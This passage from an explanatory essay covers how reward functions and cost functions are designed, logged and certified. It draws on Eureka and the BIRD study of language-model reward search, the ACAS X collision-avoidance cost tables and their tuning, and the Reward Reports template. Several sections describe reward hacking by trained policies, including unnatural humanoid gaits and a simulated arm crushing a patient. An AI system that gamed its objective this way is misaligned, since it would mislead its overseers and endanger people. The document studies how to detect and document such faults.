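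These results come from one small game with a known true score, which driving lacks, but there is little reason to expect people to do better with a dozen weights and a real car. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. A developer who did this could tune the second version freely and would have to justify changes only to the first.

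Designers can also choose very different weights for the same task. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), participants edited the reward for a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. One gave the penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the original reward. Someone who saw only the 1 would not know that another designer had chosen 7.5.

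### Programs that write rewards

Researchers now use language models for much of this tuning. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and asked it to write a reward function as code. Their system, Eureka, obtains 16 candidates, trains a policy on each, and requests 16 revisions of the best one, for five rounds in all. They ran this search five times per task, which produced 400 candidates for each task. On 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards produced better policies than rewards written by human experts. But Eureka evaluates every candidate by training with PPO, so it can overfit its rewards to that algorithm, just as people can.

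*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, puts Eureka and 13 related methods into a common framework called BIRD. The paper includes a recorded run in which Eureka designed a reward for a simulated robot arm that presses a button.

1. The language model wrote eight reward functions. It did not see the "reference reward" that came with the simulator.
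2. The program checked that each function ran properly. All eight passed.
3. The program trained a policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. It measured how often each policy completed the task. The best succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did.
5. It kept the best reward and dropped the other seven. Then it sent the language model a summary of how the winner's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version.

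When a program searches for a reward function, it leaves a complete record of the rejected candidates, because it has to express each one as code and score it to choose the best. The developer only has to keep this record, whereas someone designing reward functions by hand has to stop work to write one.

Most searches in the BIRD study ran five rounds of eight candidates, training 40 policies. On most tasks, the software paused each training run up to 20 times to record the policy's returns under its own reward and the reference reward, and its task score. If a policy's return under its own reward kept climbing while its task score fell, that would be strong evidence of reward hacking, and a reader could find such cases by sorting a table.

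The record contains less information about why candidates were dropped. In Eureka, a candidate is always dropped because another one scored higher. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a related method that keeps a written design idea with each candidate's code and training results, so a reader can compare what the reward was meant to do with what the formula does.

Ma and colleagues print a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. One revision added a term named "angular velocity penalty", evidently to discourage fast spinning. As written, the penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to its full value just above that, and then shrinks as the speed rises, with less than 1 per cent left at 1.5. Past the threshold, the hand is therefore penalised less for spinning the object faster. Because the code is printed, a reader can see this without running anything.

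An automatic log records only what the program did, so it omits the task descriptions, scores and search procedures that people chose and later abandoned. The BIRD researchers set a good example by listing 24 versions of a search procedure, each with the change tested, the amount of training and the result with its margin of error. Several versions included a check on candidates before training, which the researchers removed because it rejected none of about 600. They also rejected an idea that had improved the score by 0.15 and kept one that had improved it by 0.13, because runs with designs related to the first had collapsed on two tasks. A reader who saw only the scores would probably have guessed the opposite choice.

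### Good scores and a crushed arm

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of the trained policies and rated how fully and how naturally each performed its task. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much, so the reference reward is at fault as well as the candidate rewards.

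In another task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kN, which is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

Only two people rated the clips. Both had co-written the paper and knew the purpose of the study, but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed much better on whether a policy had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The humanoid cases required little fine judgement, since 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness. The force on the arm was measured, so it does not depend on the raters.

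Contact force is also nearly impossible to see on video. On tasks involving a patient, raters' judgments of whether the policy had succeeded correlated only weakly with the measured score (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as opening a drawer). A language model that judged policies from video frames was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores. A log that describes only how each candidate's behaviour looked could therefore miss a dangerous fault, so the log should also include measured quantities such as forces and temperatures.

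### An entry for a dropped reward

A usable entry includes the formula, the training budget, the result, any observed faults and the reason for dropping the reward. Engineers in some other industries already record rejected options in a similar way. The table shows an example entry for the pump described earlier. The imaginary team that wrote it began with γ = 0.9 and later moved to 0.99.

| Part of the entry | Example | What a certifier can do with it |
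|---|---|---|
| Formula and rest of the specification | +1 a minute for the first ten minutes of hard running, −20 for a failure; γ = 0.9; one-minute steps; episode ends at failure, or is interrupted after 60 minutes | Compute the return: hard running gains 6.5 and loses 0.8 |
| Training budget | PPO at default settings, a million steps, five runs, simulator version 12 | Repeat the training, then train for longer or with another algorithm |
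| Result | Good flow in all five runs, pump failure at minute 30 in all five | Compare with the final reward on the same measures |
| Observed fault | Motor overloaded from the first minute, bearing temperature rising steadily | Run the final policy for more than half an hour and measure the same quantities |
| Reason for dropping it | Discounting made the failure count for too little; γ raised to 0.99 | Check that the change removes the cause: gain 9.6, loss 14.8 |

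The reason for dropping a reward function is the easiest part of an entry to invent afterwards, so each entry needs a date, and the certifier should check the reason against the arithmetic. If this team had written that it dropped γ = 0.9 because training was slow, the certifier could have used the formula to find a much more serious fault, which the team might have unknowingly kept in its final reward.

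Retraining is the most informative check. A certifier can use a second algorithm to train policies on the final reward and a few dropped ones, much as Booth and colleagues did, and see whether the rewards' ranking changes. If it does, the final reward is probably tied to the developer's algorithm. The certificate should then name that algorithm and the length of training, and the developer should need a new assessment before changing either.

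### Too many candidates to read

A log can be so long that nobody reads it. Eureka's 400 candidate reward functions per task are more than a certifier could study one by one, and a developer could hide an awkward result among them without omitting anything.

Most of the rewards in the BIRD study are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, so a report can replace dozens of programs with one formula and a table of weights. This works less well for methods such as *RF-Agent*, which deliberately push the language model towards larger changes.

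The trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues could help certifiers review candidate rewards, because it can also compare two rewards with each other. A certifier could compute it for every pair of candidates on a set of stored trips, without any training or human judges, and group the candidates that rank the trips alike. For a first reading, the certifier would then need only one candidate from each group. The stored trips need to include rare and dangerous ones, or two rewards that differ only on crashes will end up in the same group.

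Later candidates in the log are not necessarily closer to the right objective, so reading it backwards from the end is unreliable. The BIRD paper measured how far the best reward of each round was from the reference reward, in 40 combinations of method and simple robot-arm task. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten, even though the search was producing better policies. A better starting point is any candidate that beat the final reward on some measure or carried a heavier safety penalty than the final reward.

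The certifier, not the developer, should make this selection, so the developer has to hand over the whole log in a form that software can search. Retraining the policies for a few randomly chosen entries would show whether the recorded results are genuine. Based on the totals in the BIRD study, training averaged roughly ten minutes on eight processor cores for each robot-arm policy and about 35 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for each humanoid policy. Industrial simulators may be much slower, but retraining five or ten entries should usually still be practical.

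## ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system computed from a cost function

Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that warn pilots of a likely mid-air collision and instruct them to climb, descend or level off. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its decision rule for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA intends ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they wrote a cost function and a statistical model of aircraft in flight, from which a computer calculated the decision rule. RTCA, a US body that drafts avionics standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have published standards for the system, DO-385 and ED-256, so a policy produced by an optimiser has gone through aviation's ordinary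 standards process.

Lincoln Laboratory computed the decision rule in its reports by dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s, rather than by trial-and-error learning. Dynamic programming takes the probability of every consequence from a known model and finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation on a grid. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same inputs gets the same rule, whereas two training runs on the same reward can end in different policies. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, nevertheless describes the systems as using machine learning.

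ACAS X therefore avoids two problems with learned policies. Training cannot stop too early, and the cost function cannot suit one learning algorithm but fail with another, as the rewards in Booth and colleagues' grid game did. The remaining risk is in the inputs. If the model is wrong about how pilots react, the best rule for the model may be a poor one for real aircraft, so a certifier needs to see the model as well as the cost function.

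### Rules whose reasons were lost

The US Congress required TCAS after two collisions over California, which killed 144 people in 1978 and 82 in 1986. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and alerts the pilots if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small. Its developers then added many more rules to cope with noisy sensors and with pilots who respond late or not at all.

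*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), the report that first proposed the new approach, describes TCAS as containing "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An engineer who does not know why a rule is there can hardly judge whether it is safe to remove. A recent correction to one part of the logic had caused unexpected effects elsewhere. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

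Holland and colleagues also report that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas occur during normal operations. About half occur when two aircraft legally pass each other with 500 feet of vertical separation.

### Fifteen million situations

The laboratory framed the problem as a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. These probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes the state with five variables.

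| State variable | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | ±4,000 ft | 31 |
| Own vertical speed | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Time to a potential near collision | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Status of the current advisory | | 19 |

Multiplied together, these give about 15 million states. In each state the system can choose among up to eleven actions, which include issuing no advisory, "do not climb", "do not descend", maintaining the present rate, and climbing or descending at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. All the advisories are vertical because ACAS X for large aircraft keeps the ones pilots know from TCAS.

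*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) derives its transition probabilities from a simple model of flight. The model assumes that aircraft not following an advisory accelerate up and down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The calculation approximates this distribution with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has a weight of one third. In the other four, each with a weight of one sixth, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or down by one standard deviation.

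The model also has to include how the pilot responds. In the basic version, the pilot begins to follow a first advisory after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g, and follows any later change after three seconds, at a third of g. As a result, the computed rule issued no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because the cost function penalizes alerts and a pilot who always needs five seconds could not respond in time. Real pilots sometimes react sooner, so an alert in those seconds might save them.

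Pilots may also disobey the system's instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed its TCAS instruction and the other followed a conflicting one from the air traffic controller. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a rule optimised for perfectly predictable pilots can become less safe when pilots deviate from the expected response, and they extend the method to uncertain responses. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the pilot model behind the actual ACAS X logic gave some probability to a wide range of response delays.

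### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming starts at the end. Write J₀(s) = 0 for the cost still to come when no steps are left in state s. The expected cost with k steps left is then

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Jₖ₋₁(s′)],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that could follow. The program fills in the costs one second before a possible collision, uses them to calculate the costs two seconds before, and continues backwards. In this way it accounts for every possible path of the two aircraft without listing them.

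The horizon is easy to work out from the reports. Each step lasts one second, the countdown on the grid starts at 40 seconds, and there is no discount factor, so γ = 1. A near collision 30 seconds ahead therefore counts in full, whereas the pump's failure 30 steps ahead had almost no weight under γ = 0.9. The calculation is simplified by treating the time to closest approach as known and counting down steadily. Aircraft can turn, so in flight the system estimates a probability for each possible time and uses these probabilities to average the costs.

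The result is a lookup table containing the expected cost of every permitted advisory in every state. The 2011 version took up 263 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core computed it in less than a minute. Once a second, the equipment on board estimates which states the two aircraft might be in, averages the stored costs over those states and issues the advisory with the lowest average. In a simulated encounter from the 2011 report, a descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.012, no advisory 0.013 and a climb 0.020, so the system issued "descend" and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter under TCAS, which ordered a climb and then reversed it, they passed 94 feet apart.

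The 2011 and 2013 reports both mistakenly include a minimum over all advisories in the formula for the cost of a particular advisory. If the formula were applied as printed, every advisory in a state would have the same cost and the table would be useless. The surrounding text makes the intended formula clear, and the software evidently computes the costs correctly, but a certifier who wants to recompute a table should ask for the code.

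People cannot read millions of numbers, so the laboratory draws plots in which colours show the best advisory for each altitude difference and time to collision. These plots revealed the missing alerts in the last five seconds. They also showed a notch where the rule delays an alert because the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and it is still unclear which will end up higher. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it is sensible because it avoids advisories that the system would soon have to reverse. Each plot fixes the two vertical speeds and the advisory status, so showing the whole 2013 grid would take 25 × 25 × 19 = 11,875 plots.

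### What an alert costs

The laboratory published cost functions in 2011 and 2013. Both assign a cost of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A corrective advisory requires the pilot to change the vertical speed, and a preventive advisory only forbids a change.

| Event | Cost in 2011 | Cost in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
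| Alert | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Reversal, such as from climb to descend | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Weakening an advisory | | 0.001 |
| Switching advisories | | 0.001 |
| Change in vertical speed | | 0.00003 |
| Corrective advisory, aircraft more than 500 ft apart in altitude | | 0.01 |
| Corrective advisory, more than 1,000 ft apart | | 0.03 |
| Crossing the other aircraft's altitude, more than 500 ft apart | | 0.01 |
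| "Maintain" advisory at less than 1,500 ft/min | | 1 |
| Prohibited change of advisory | | 1 |
| Preventive advisory while crossing | | 1 |
| No advisory | −0.0001 | −0.000000001 |
| "Do not climb" or "do not descend" | | −0.0001 |
| "Maintain" advisory | | −0.0004 |

These numbers determine how many nuisance alerts count as much as one near collision. If we ignore the smaller terms, an alert with a penalty of 0.01 is justified when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. With a penalty of 0.0025, the threshold is a quarter of a percentage point. The 2011 designers therefore treated one near collision as equivalent to 100 alerts, and the 2013 designers treated it as equivalent to 400. A pilot or regulator can judge that ratio without understanding dynamic programming. It serves the same purpose as the crash rate that Knox and colleagues calculated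 for driving rewards.

The altitude terms raise the threshold for alerting in situations where alerts are usually unnecessary. If each term applies once, a corrective advisory against an aircraft 600 feet above adds 0.0125 to the total cost, so it has to lower the risk by five times as much as one against an aircraft 400 feet above. The higher threshold fits the finding that about half of all TCAS alerts involved legal 500-foot separation. Holland and colleagues report that their version of ACAS X gave no alert when two level aircraft approached head-on 500 feet apart, whereas TCAS always did, and that it issued 67 per cent fewer alerts in such encounters overall.

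Some entries in the table would raise questions for a certifier. For example, the table gives no unit for the cost of changing vertical speed. If the unit is feet per minute, a change of 1,500 feet per minute would cost 0.045, as much as 18 alerts. If it is feet per second, the same change would cost 0.00075, less than a third of the cost of one alert.

The system collects the reward for issuing no advisory every second, but the bottom of the table doesn't specify whether it also collects the reward for "do not climb" every second or only once, when it issues the advisory. If it collected that reward every second, holding the advisory for 40 seconds would earn 0.004. This is more than the penalty for alerting, so the best policy would be to issue pointless advisories in an empty sky. Plots of the finished policy show it alerting less than TCAS, so the system presumably collects the reward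 only once.

The documents give little justification for the cost values. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the 2011 costs "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from keeping the cost of an alert well below that of a near collision. They gave strengthening a lower cost than reversing because it requires a less severe manoeuvre. In 2013 reversing has the lower cost, and Asmar and Kochenderfer explain only that the values followed several rounds of tuning. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a set of slides by an FAA official (Castle, 2014), is the newest of the three documents but illustrates the method with the 2011 values, so someone who relied on it would not have had the 2013 values.

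The 2011 report does show how the system would have behaved with other alert costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied that cost from zero to one, kept the others fixed, and plotted the probability of a near collision against the frequency of alerts. Near zero, the system alerts constantly and is very safe. Near one, it rarely alerts and more near collisions occur. The designers can then choose the point that meets the required level of safety with the fewest alerts. Such a curve documents a range of rejected alternatives in one figure, and would have made most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined much easier to judge.

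### Costs that apply only in flight

The 2013 cost table describes only part of the objective. The optimised costs can depend only on the current state and action, so a penalty that depends on earlier events, such as one for changing an advisory issued less than ten seconds ago, would need additional state variables and a much larger grid. Instead, the equipment adds such penalties in flight to the costs from the lookup table.

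These additions are large. A reversal within ten seconds of the previous advisory adds a further penalty of 0.05, six times the 0.008 in the optimised cost function. Starting a new advisory within ten seconds of ending the last one also adds 0.05. Some penalties are infinite and act as prohibitions. After take-off the system issues no advisories until the aircraft climbs through 1,100 feet, and during descent it issues them down to 900 feet. The gap prevents the system from switching on and off when an aircraft flies level near the limit.

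When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, they must avoid choosing the same direction. If they choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its choice and the other must reverse. ACAS X also implements this rule through penalties applied in flight. But the costs in its lookup table were computed as if the other aircraft had no such system and future advisories were unrestricted. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that this may make the stored costs inaccurate. They considered optimising both aircraft together, but earlier work had found that simpler schemes performed better.

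The deployed policy therefore combines an optimal solution to a simplified problem with a set of corrections, and is not optimal for any one cost function in the reports. A certifier who read only the first list of costs would badly misjudge how readily the system reverses an advisory.

### Nine rounds in fifteen months

Between the first cost function and the flight test planned for August 2013, the team revised the logic repeatedly. Holland and colleagues count nine iterations in fifteen months. Castle describes the procedure as it stood in 2014, when a program did much of the searching:

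1. Analysts write an initial objective that combines the performance measures they care about.
2. The program picks values for design parameters such as the cost of a reversal, and computes a lookup table in about five minutes.
3. It simulates encounters with this table for about 20 minutes and scores the results.
4. It fits a fast approximation to the scores so far, and within seconds uses it to suggest the next values.
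5. About once a week, the analysts compare the best candidates, consider results from flight tests and operational studies, and change the objective.

At 20 minutes per cycle, one computer could test about 500 candidates a week. The slides do not give a total, but one chart compares Run 11 and TCAS with what appear to be six candidates, numbered 90, 94, 105, 192, 200 and 283, so the search probably produced at least a few hundred.

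The design parameters on the slides include the random acceleration assumed in the model of flight, so the designers could change how unpredictable the modeled aircraft were if that produced a better rule. This is legitimate, much like choosing a discount factor because training runs well with it. But a certifier who finds a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared in the specification should not assume that someone measured it. In the 2011 report the figure was an assumption, although the report notes that radar data could supply an estimate.

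Holland and colleagues judged each iteration on three groups of measures. The first was safety, measured by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The second covered disruption to normal traffic, especially alerts that force a climb or descent. The third covered behaviour that might confuse pilots or make them trust the system less, such as reversals and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

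All nine iterations were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the early ones behaved in ways no pilot would have accepted.

| Early fault | Change | Last iteration, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| More forced climbs and descents than TCAS in the first three iterations | Higher cost for alerts, new charge based on how far the advisory departs from the current vertical speed | 28 per cent fewer |
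| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for reversals, infinite cost for a second one | About two thirds fewer |
| 54 per cent more altitude crossings | Tuning to encourage crossings only in acceptable encounters | 53 per cent fewer |

In one simulated encounter, the first iteration issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. If that version used the 2011 penalty of 0.01 per reversal, the ten reversals together added only a tenth of the penalty for a near collision, so the cost function did little to discourage them.

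Entries like these come close to the log of dropped rewards that a certifier of a learned policy would want. They describe the fault, the term that changed and the effect, but they omit the cost values, so the history is impossible to follow. Holland and colleagues report raising the costs of alerts and reversals during the fifteen months, yet both costs are lower in the 2013 table than in the 2011 one. Perhaps the first iteration started from much lower values, or the penalties applied in flight replaced part of their effect. Nine dated copies of the cost function would have shown the reason.

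Later versions did not always improve on earlier ones. On recorded traffic, TCAS alerted in 140,265 encounters. According to Castle, Run 9 of ACAS X alerted in 70 per cent as many, and Run 11, the first version the team tuned for altimeter errors, alerted in 85 per cent as many. For Run 12, the figure was 67 per cent with the existing sensors and 61 per cent with satellite-based position reports. Run 12 also had fewer near collisions than Run 11 when both aircraft carried the system.

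ACAS X did not meet the requirement to match TCAS on every measure in at least one respect. It strengthened advisories 6 per cent more often, because it starts with the mildest instruction that seems safe and increases it if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS tends to issue a strong instruction and weaken it later. In the recorded traffic, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. Most pilots would probably accept this trade-off, but the documentation should record the exception for certifiers working from the stated requirement.

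Parallel runway approaches were harder to handle. In 2012, ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS in these encounters because its model did not include them. The developers made a separate version for parallel approaches, with its own lookup table.

### How strong the comparison with TCAS is

In the last of the nine iterations, ACAS X had a simulated risk ratio of 1.48 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS. It removed nearly all of the near collisions and caused about half as many new ones as TCAS did. The simulated encounters came from a statistical model of US airspace based on nine months of radar recordings, so the test did not rely on the simplified model used in the optimisation. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) used between 1.3 and 2.3 million simulated encounters for each combination of equipped and unequipped aircraft.

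An earlier result, from the 2011 report, deserves less weight because its encounters came from the same model that the optimiser used to compute the logic. In a million head-on encounters, the new logic allowed 3 near collisions and TCAS allowed 169. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe these encounters as a stress test that does not estimate performance in real airspace.

The alert counts have a different weakness because they come mainly from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. These replays can show where ACAS X avoids a needless TCAS alert, but they are much worse at revealing needless alerts that only ACAS X would give, because the collection leaves out encounters where TCAS stayed silent. The team partly filled this gap with separate models of particular procedures. The reduction in alerts is probably real, given how much smaller the alerting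 region is in the logic plots, but the counts may overstate it.

The published percentages are also inconsistent. Holland and colleagues report a 50 per cent reduction in alerts in one passage and 59 per cent in another, and they give the reduction in reversals as both 68 and 65 per cent. Nothing important depends on these differences, but a certifier would need to know which iteration and which set of encounters produced each figure.

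The simulations for the nine iterations used a standard model of pilot response, which is reasonable for comparing two systems but overstates how well both perform. The team planned further tests with varied pilot responses and with people in the simulator.

### What went to the standards bodies

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered how to certify such a system. They expected rigorous simulation and flight tests to remain the core of the process, as for TCAS. Certification would change little if engineers used the optimiser only for ideas and still wrote the rules by hand. But if the computed logic itself went into aircraft, engineers might be unable to understand it directly, so examining it would not be enough and the safety community would also need confidence in the methods that produced it.

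The laboratory planned to build the standard around the lookup table. Manufacturers would receive the same certified table and write a small amount of code to consult it, which leaves less room for mistakes than the long pseudocode of TCAS. A set of test encounters would show whether each manufacturer's equipment gave the right advisories. An airline would update the system by loading a new table, without changing the code. Holland and colleagues expected RTCA and EUROCAE to begin drafting the standard in October 2013. The FAA's first flight test, planned for August 2013, was to run ACAS X logic on existing TCAS sensors. It would cover twelve scenarios from existing and future traffic procedures, as well as scripted conflicts, multiple threats and encounters near closely spaced parallel runways.

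A manufacturer can build the equipment without seeing the cost function. Test encounters can confirm that a unit looks up the right number, but not that the number reflects an acceptable trade-off between alerts and collisions. To judge that trade-off, an outsider has to turn to the public laboratory reports. But both published cost functions date from before drafting of the standard began and before Run 12, which changed the behaviour considerably, so an outsider cannot assume that either one is the objective behind the standard table.

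An outside certifier who had the final costs and the final model could check far more than is possible for a learned policy. Computing the table took about five minutes in 2014, so the certifier could recompute it and compare it entry by entry with the one installed in aircraft. The certifier could then halve the cost of an alert or assume slower pilots, recompute the table, and see which advisories change.

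## Reward Reports, a proposed document for systems that optimise

An outsider who wants the history of the ACAS X cost function has to piece it together from several laboratory reports and a set of slides. Gilbert and colleagues propose putting this kind of information in a single document, called a Reward Report. It describes what a system optimises and why, and the developers revise it for as long as the system runs. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper published a few months earlier, had presented the idea to regulators and named certification of such systems, domain by domain, as the long-term goal.

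### What datasheets and model cards leave out

Machine-learning developers already use two standard forms of documentation. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how it was collected and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model, with its recommended uses, measured performance and any known ethical problems. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes the best-known model card, which covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card compares the program's errors across age, gender and race.

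Neither datasheets nor model cards have a place for the objective. A datasheet for the pump controller described earlier would list its sensor readings, and a model card would report good flow and no faults in 20-minute tests. Both could be accurate and complete without mentioning that the developers had trained the controller with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

Gilbert and colleagues also object that both forms describe something fixed, whereas a system in use affects the data and surroundings it depends on. They distinguish three kinds of feedback, which *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a thermostat. In control feedback, the policy chooses each action from what it observes, as when the thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. In behavioural feedback, the results of past actions change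 the policy itself, as when a smart thermostat adjusts its settings after a winter of measurements. In exogenous feedback, the surroundings change in response to the system, as when the occupants dress differently and their new habits affect the temperatures the thermostat measures.

Behavioural feedback means the policy in use may no longer be the one a certifier examined. Exogenous feedback can make old test results misleading even if the policy never changes.

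Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card after every update wouldn't solve the problem, because the cards would still omit why the developers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. This is a good argument for recording more than performance, but it doesn't show that the record has to be a separate document, since developers could add the same questions to a model card.

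Mehta and colleagues make a stronger case against relying on model cards alone. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, combines several models that generate replies, check them for safety and filter users' feedback. A card for each model would explain little, because each model's performance depends on the others.

They find the opposite fault in government impact assessments, which describe a system's effects but neglect its design. Canada's questionnaire asks mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short answers. But two researchers who read a partly published filing on the social network Weibo concluded that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed what the filing said.

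### The six parts of the template

| Part | What the developers describe |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates during which the reward function is in force, contacts, related papers |
| Optimisation intent | Purpose, planning horizon, reasons for using a learned policy, measures inside and outside the reward, known reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Agencies and people affected, explanations the system offers, ways to contest its decisions |
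| Implementation | Reward and its weights, observations and actions, measurement, algorithm, data, limitations, engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | Simulator or test data, results, how well they predict real use, required standards |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, events that trigger an update, changelog |

The template asks for the planning horizon along with the system's purpose. In the policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues use a self-driving car to show why the horizon matters. If it is too short, the car may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign. If it is too long, the car may crawl to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles ahead. Lambert and colleagues note that researchers often adjust the horizon until they get the behaviour they want, but that in real use the choice also determines which burdens fall on other people.

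However, the template does not include the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rule for ending an episode. A developer could answer the question with "about two minutes", and a certifier would still be unable to calculate a return.

In the same part, the developers explain why they did not use a fixed model or a hand-designed policy. For the pump, the obvious alternative is a rule that slows the motor when the bearing gets too hot. If a learned policy gives only slightly better flow than this rule, a certifier may reasonably prefer the rule because it is much easier to check.

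Developers also have to list any measures that they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. These measures help detect reward hacking, since the policy was not trained to improve them. But developers may leave out a measure that matters to the public by mistake, and their explanation helps a certifier tell whether the omission was deliberate.

The template's implementation section covers how the developers chose the scaling of the reward terms and whether they tried other algorithms. Both details would help a certifier judge whether the reward suits only one training set-up, as Booth and colleagues found for many rewards in their grid game.

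The evaluation part has a place for developers to compare, "if applicable", the behaviour that results from counterfactual specifications, meaning other choices of observations, actions and so on. The ACAS X designers' plot of near collisions against alerts for different alert costs would fit very well here. In the policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues had asked for more, including reward metrics that designers "considered, but ultimately rejected". The later template has no field for rejected reward functions. Developers could put entries like the one for the pump's dropped reward under counterfactual specifications, but the template has no instruction to do so.

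The system maintenance section is the part most relevant to how long a certificate should remain valid. Its update triggers are events that require developers to revisit the report, such as a safety measure crossing a set threshold. A certifier could use the same triggers as conditions for a new assessment. The changelog records each revision with its date and reason, and Gilbert and colleagues regard it as the main difference between a Reward Report and other documentation.

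### A traffic controller that never existed

The paper's most detailed example is hypothetical but uses Project Flow, a real simulator for studying how self-driving cars could smooth traffic. Gilbert and colleagues imagined that the Project Flow team used it to develop a controller for a stretch of State Route 24 near Oakland, where vehicles leaving the freeway cause waves of stop-and-go traffic. Caltrans, California's transport department, deploys and manages the controller, which recommends accelerations to connected self-driving cars. These cars then influence the human drivers around them.

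The report gives the full reward for each step, including the weights:

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0).

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed (90 km/h), and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between controlled car i and the vehicle ahead. A collision ends the simulation but carries no penalty of its own. Without the constant 25, every step would score zero or less, and the policy could raise its total score by causing a crash early.

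Below the desired speed, the first two terms add up to v, so the reward is the speed of the traffic minus a small penalty for following too closely. If ten controlled cars each drive half a second behind the vehicle ahead, which is 12.5 metres at 90 km/h, the penalty is 0.5, and the policy can offset it by raising the speed of the traffic by 1.8 km/h.

A certifier could also work out how many collisions the reward tolerates, much as Knox and colleagues did for individual cars. The report gives a discount factor γ of 0.999. If a collision ends the run with probability q at each step, traffic moving steadily at speed v has an expected return of

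G = v/(1 − γ(1 − q)), or roughly v/(0.001 + q),

leaving aside the penalty for close following. Traffic at 20 metres per second without collisions has a return of 20,000. Traffic at 25 metres per second has the same return when q is about 0.00025, or one collision every 4,000 steps. Each step lasts a fifth of a second, so the reward treats an increase from 72 to 90 km/h as worth a collision about every 13 minutes.

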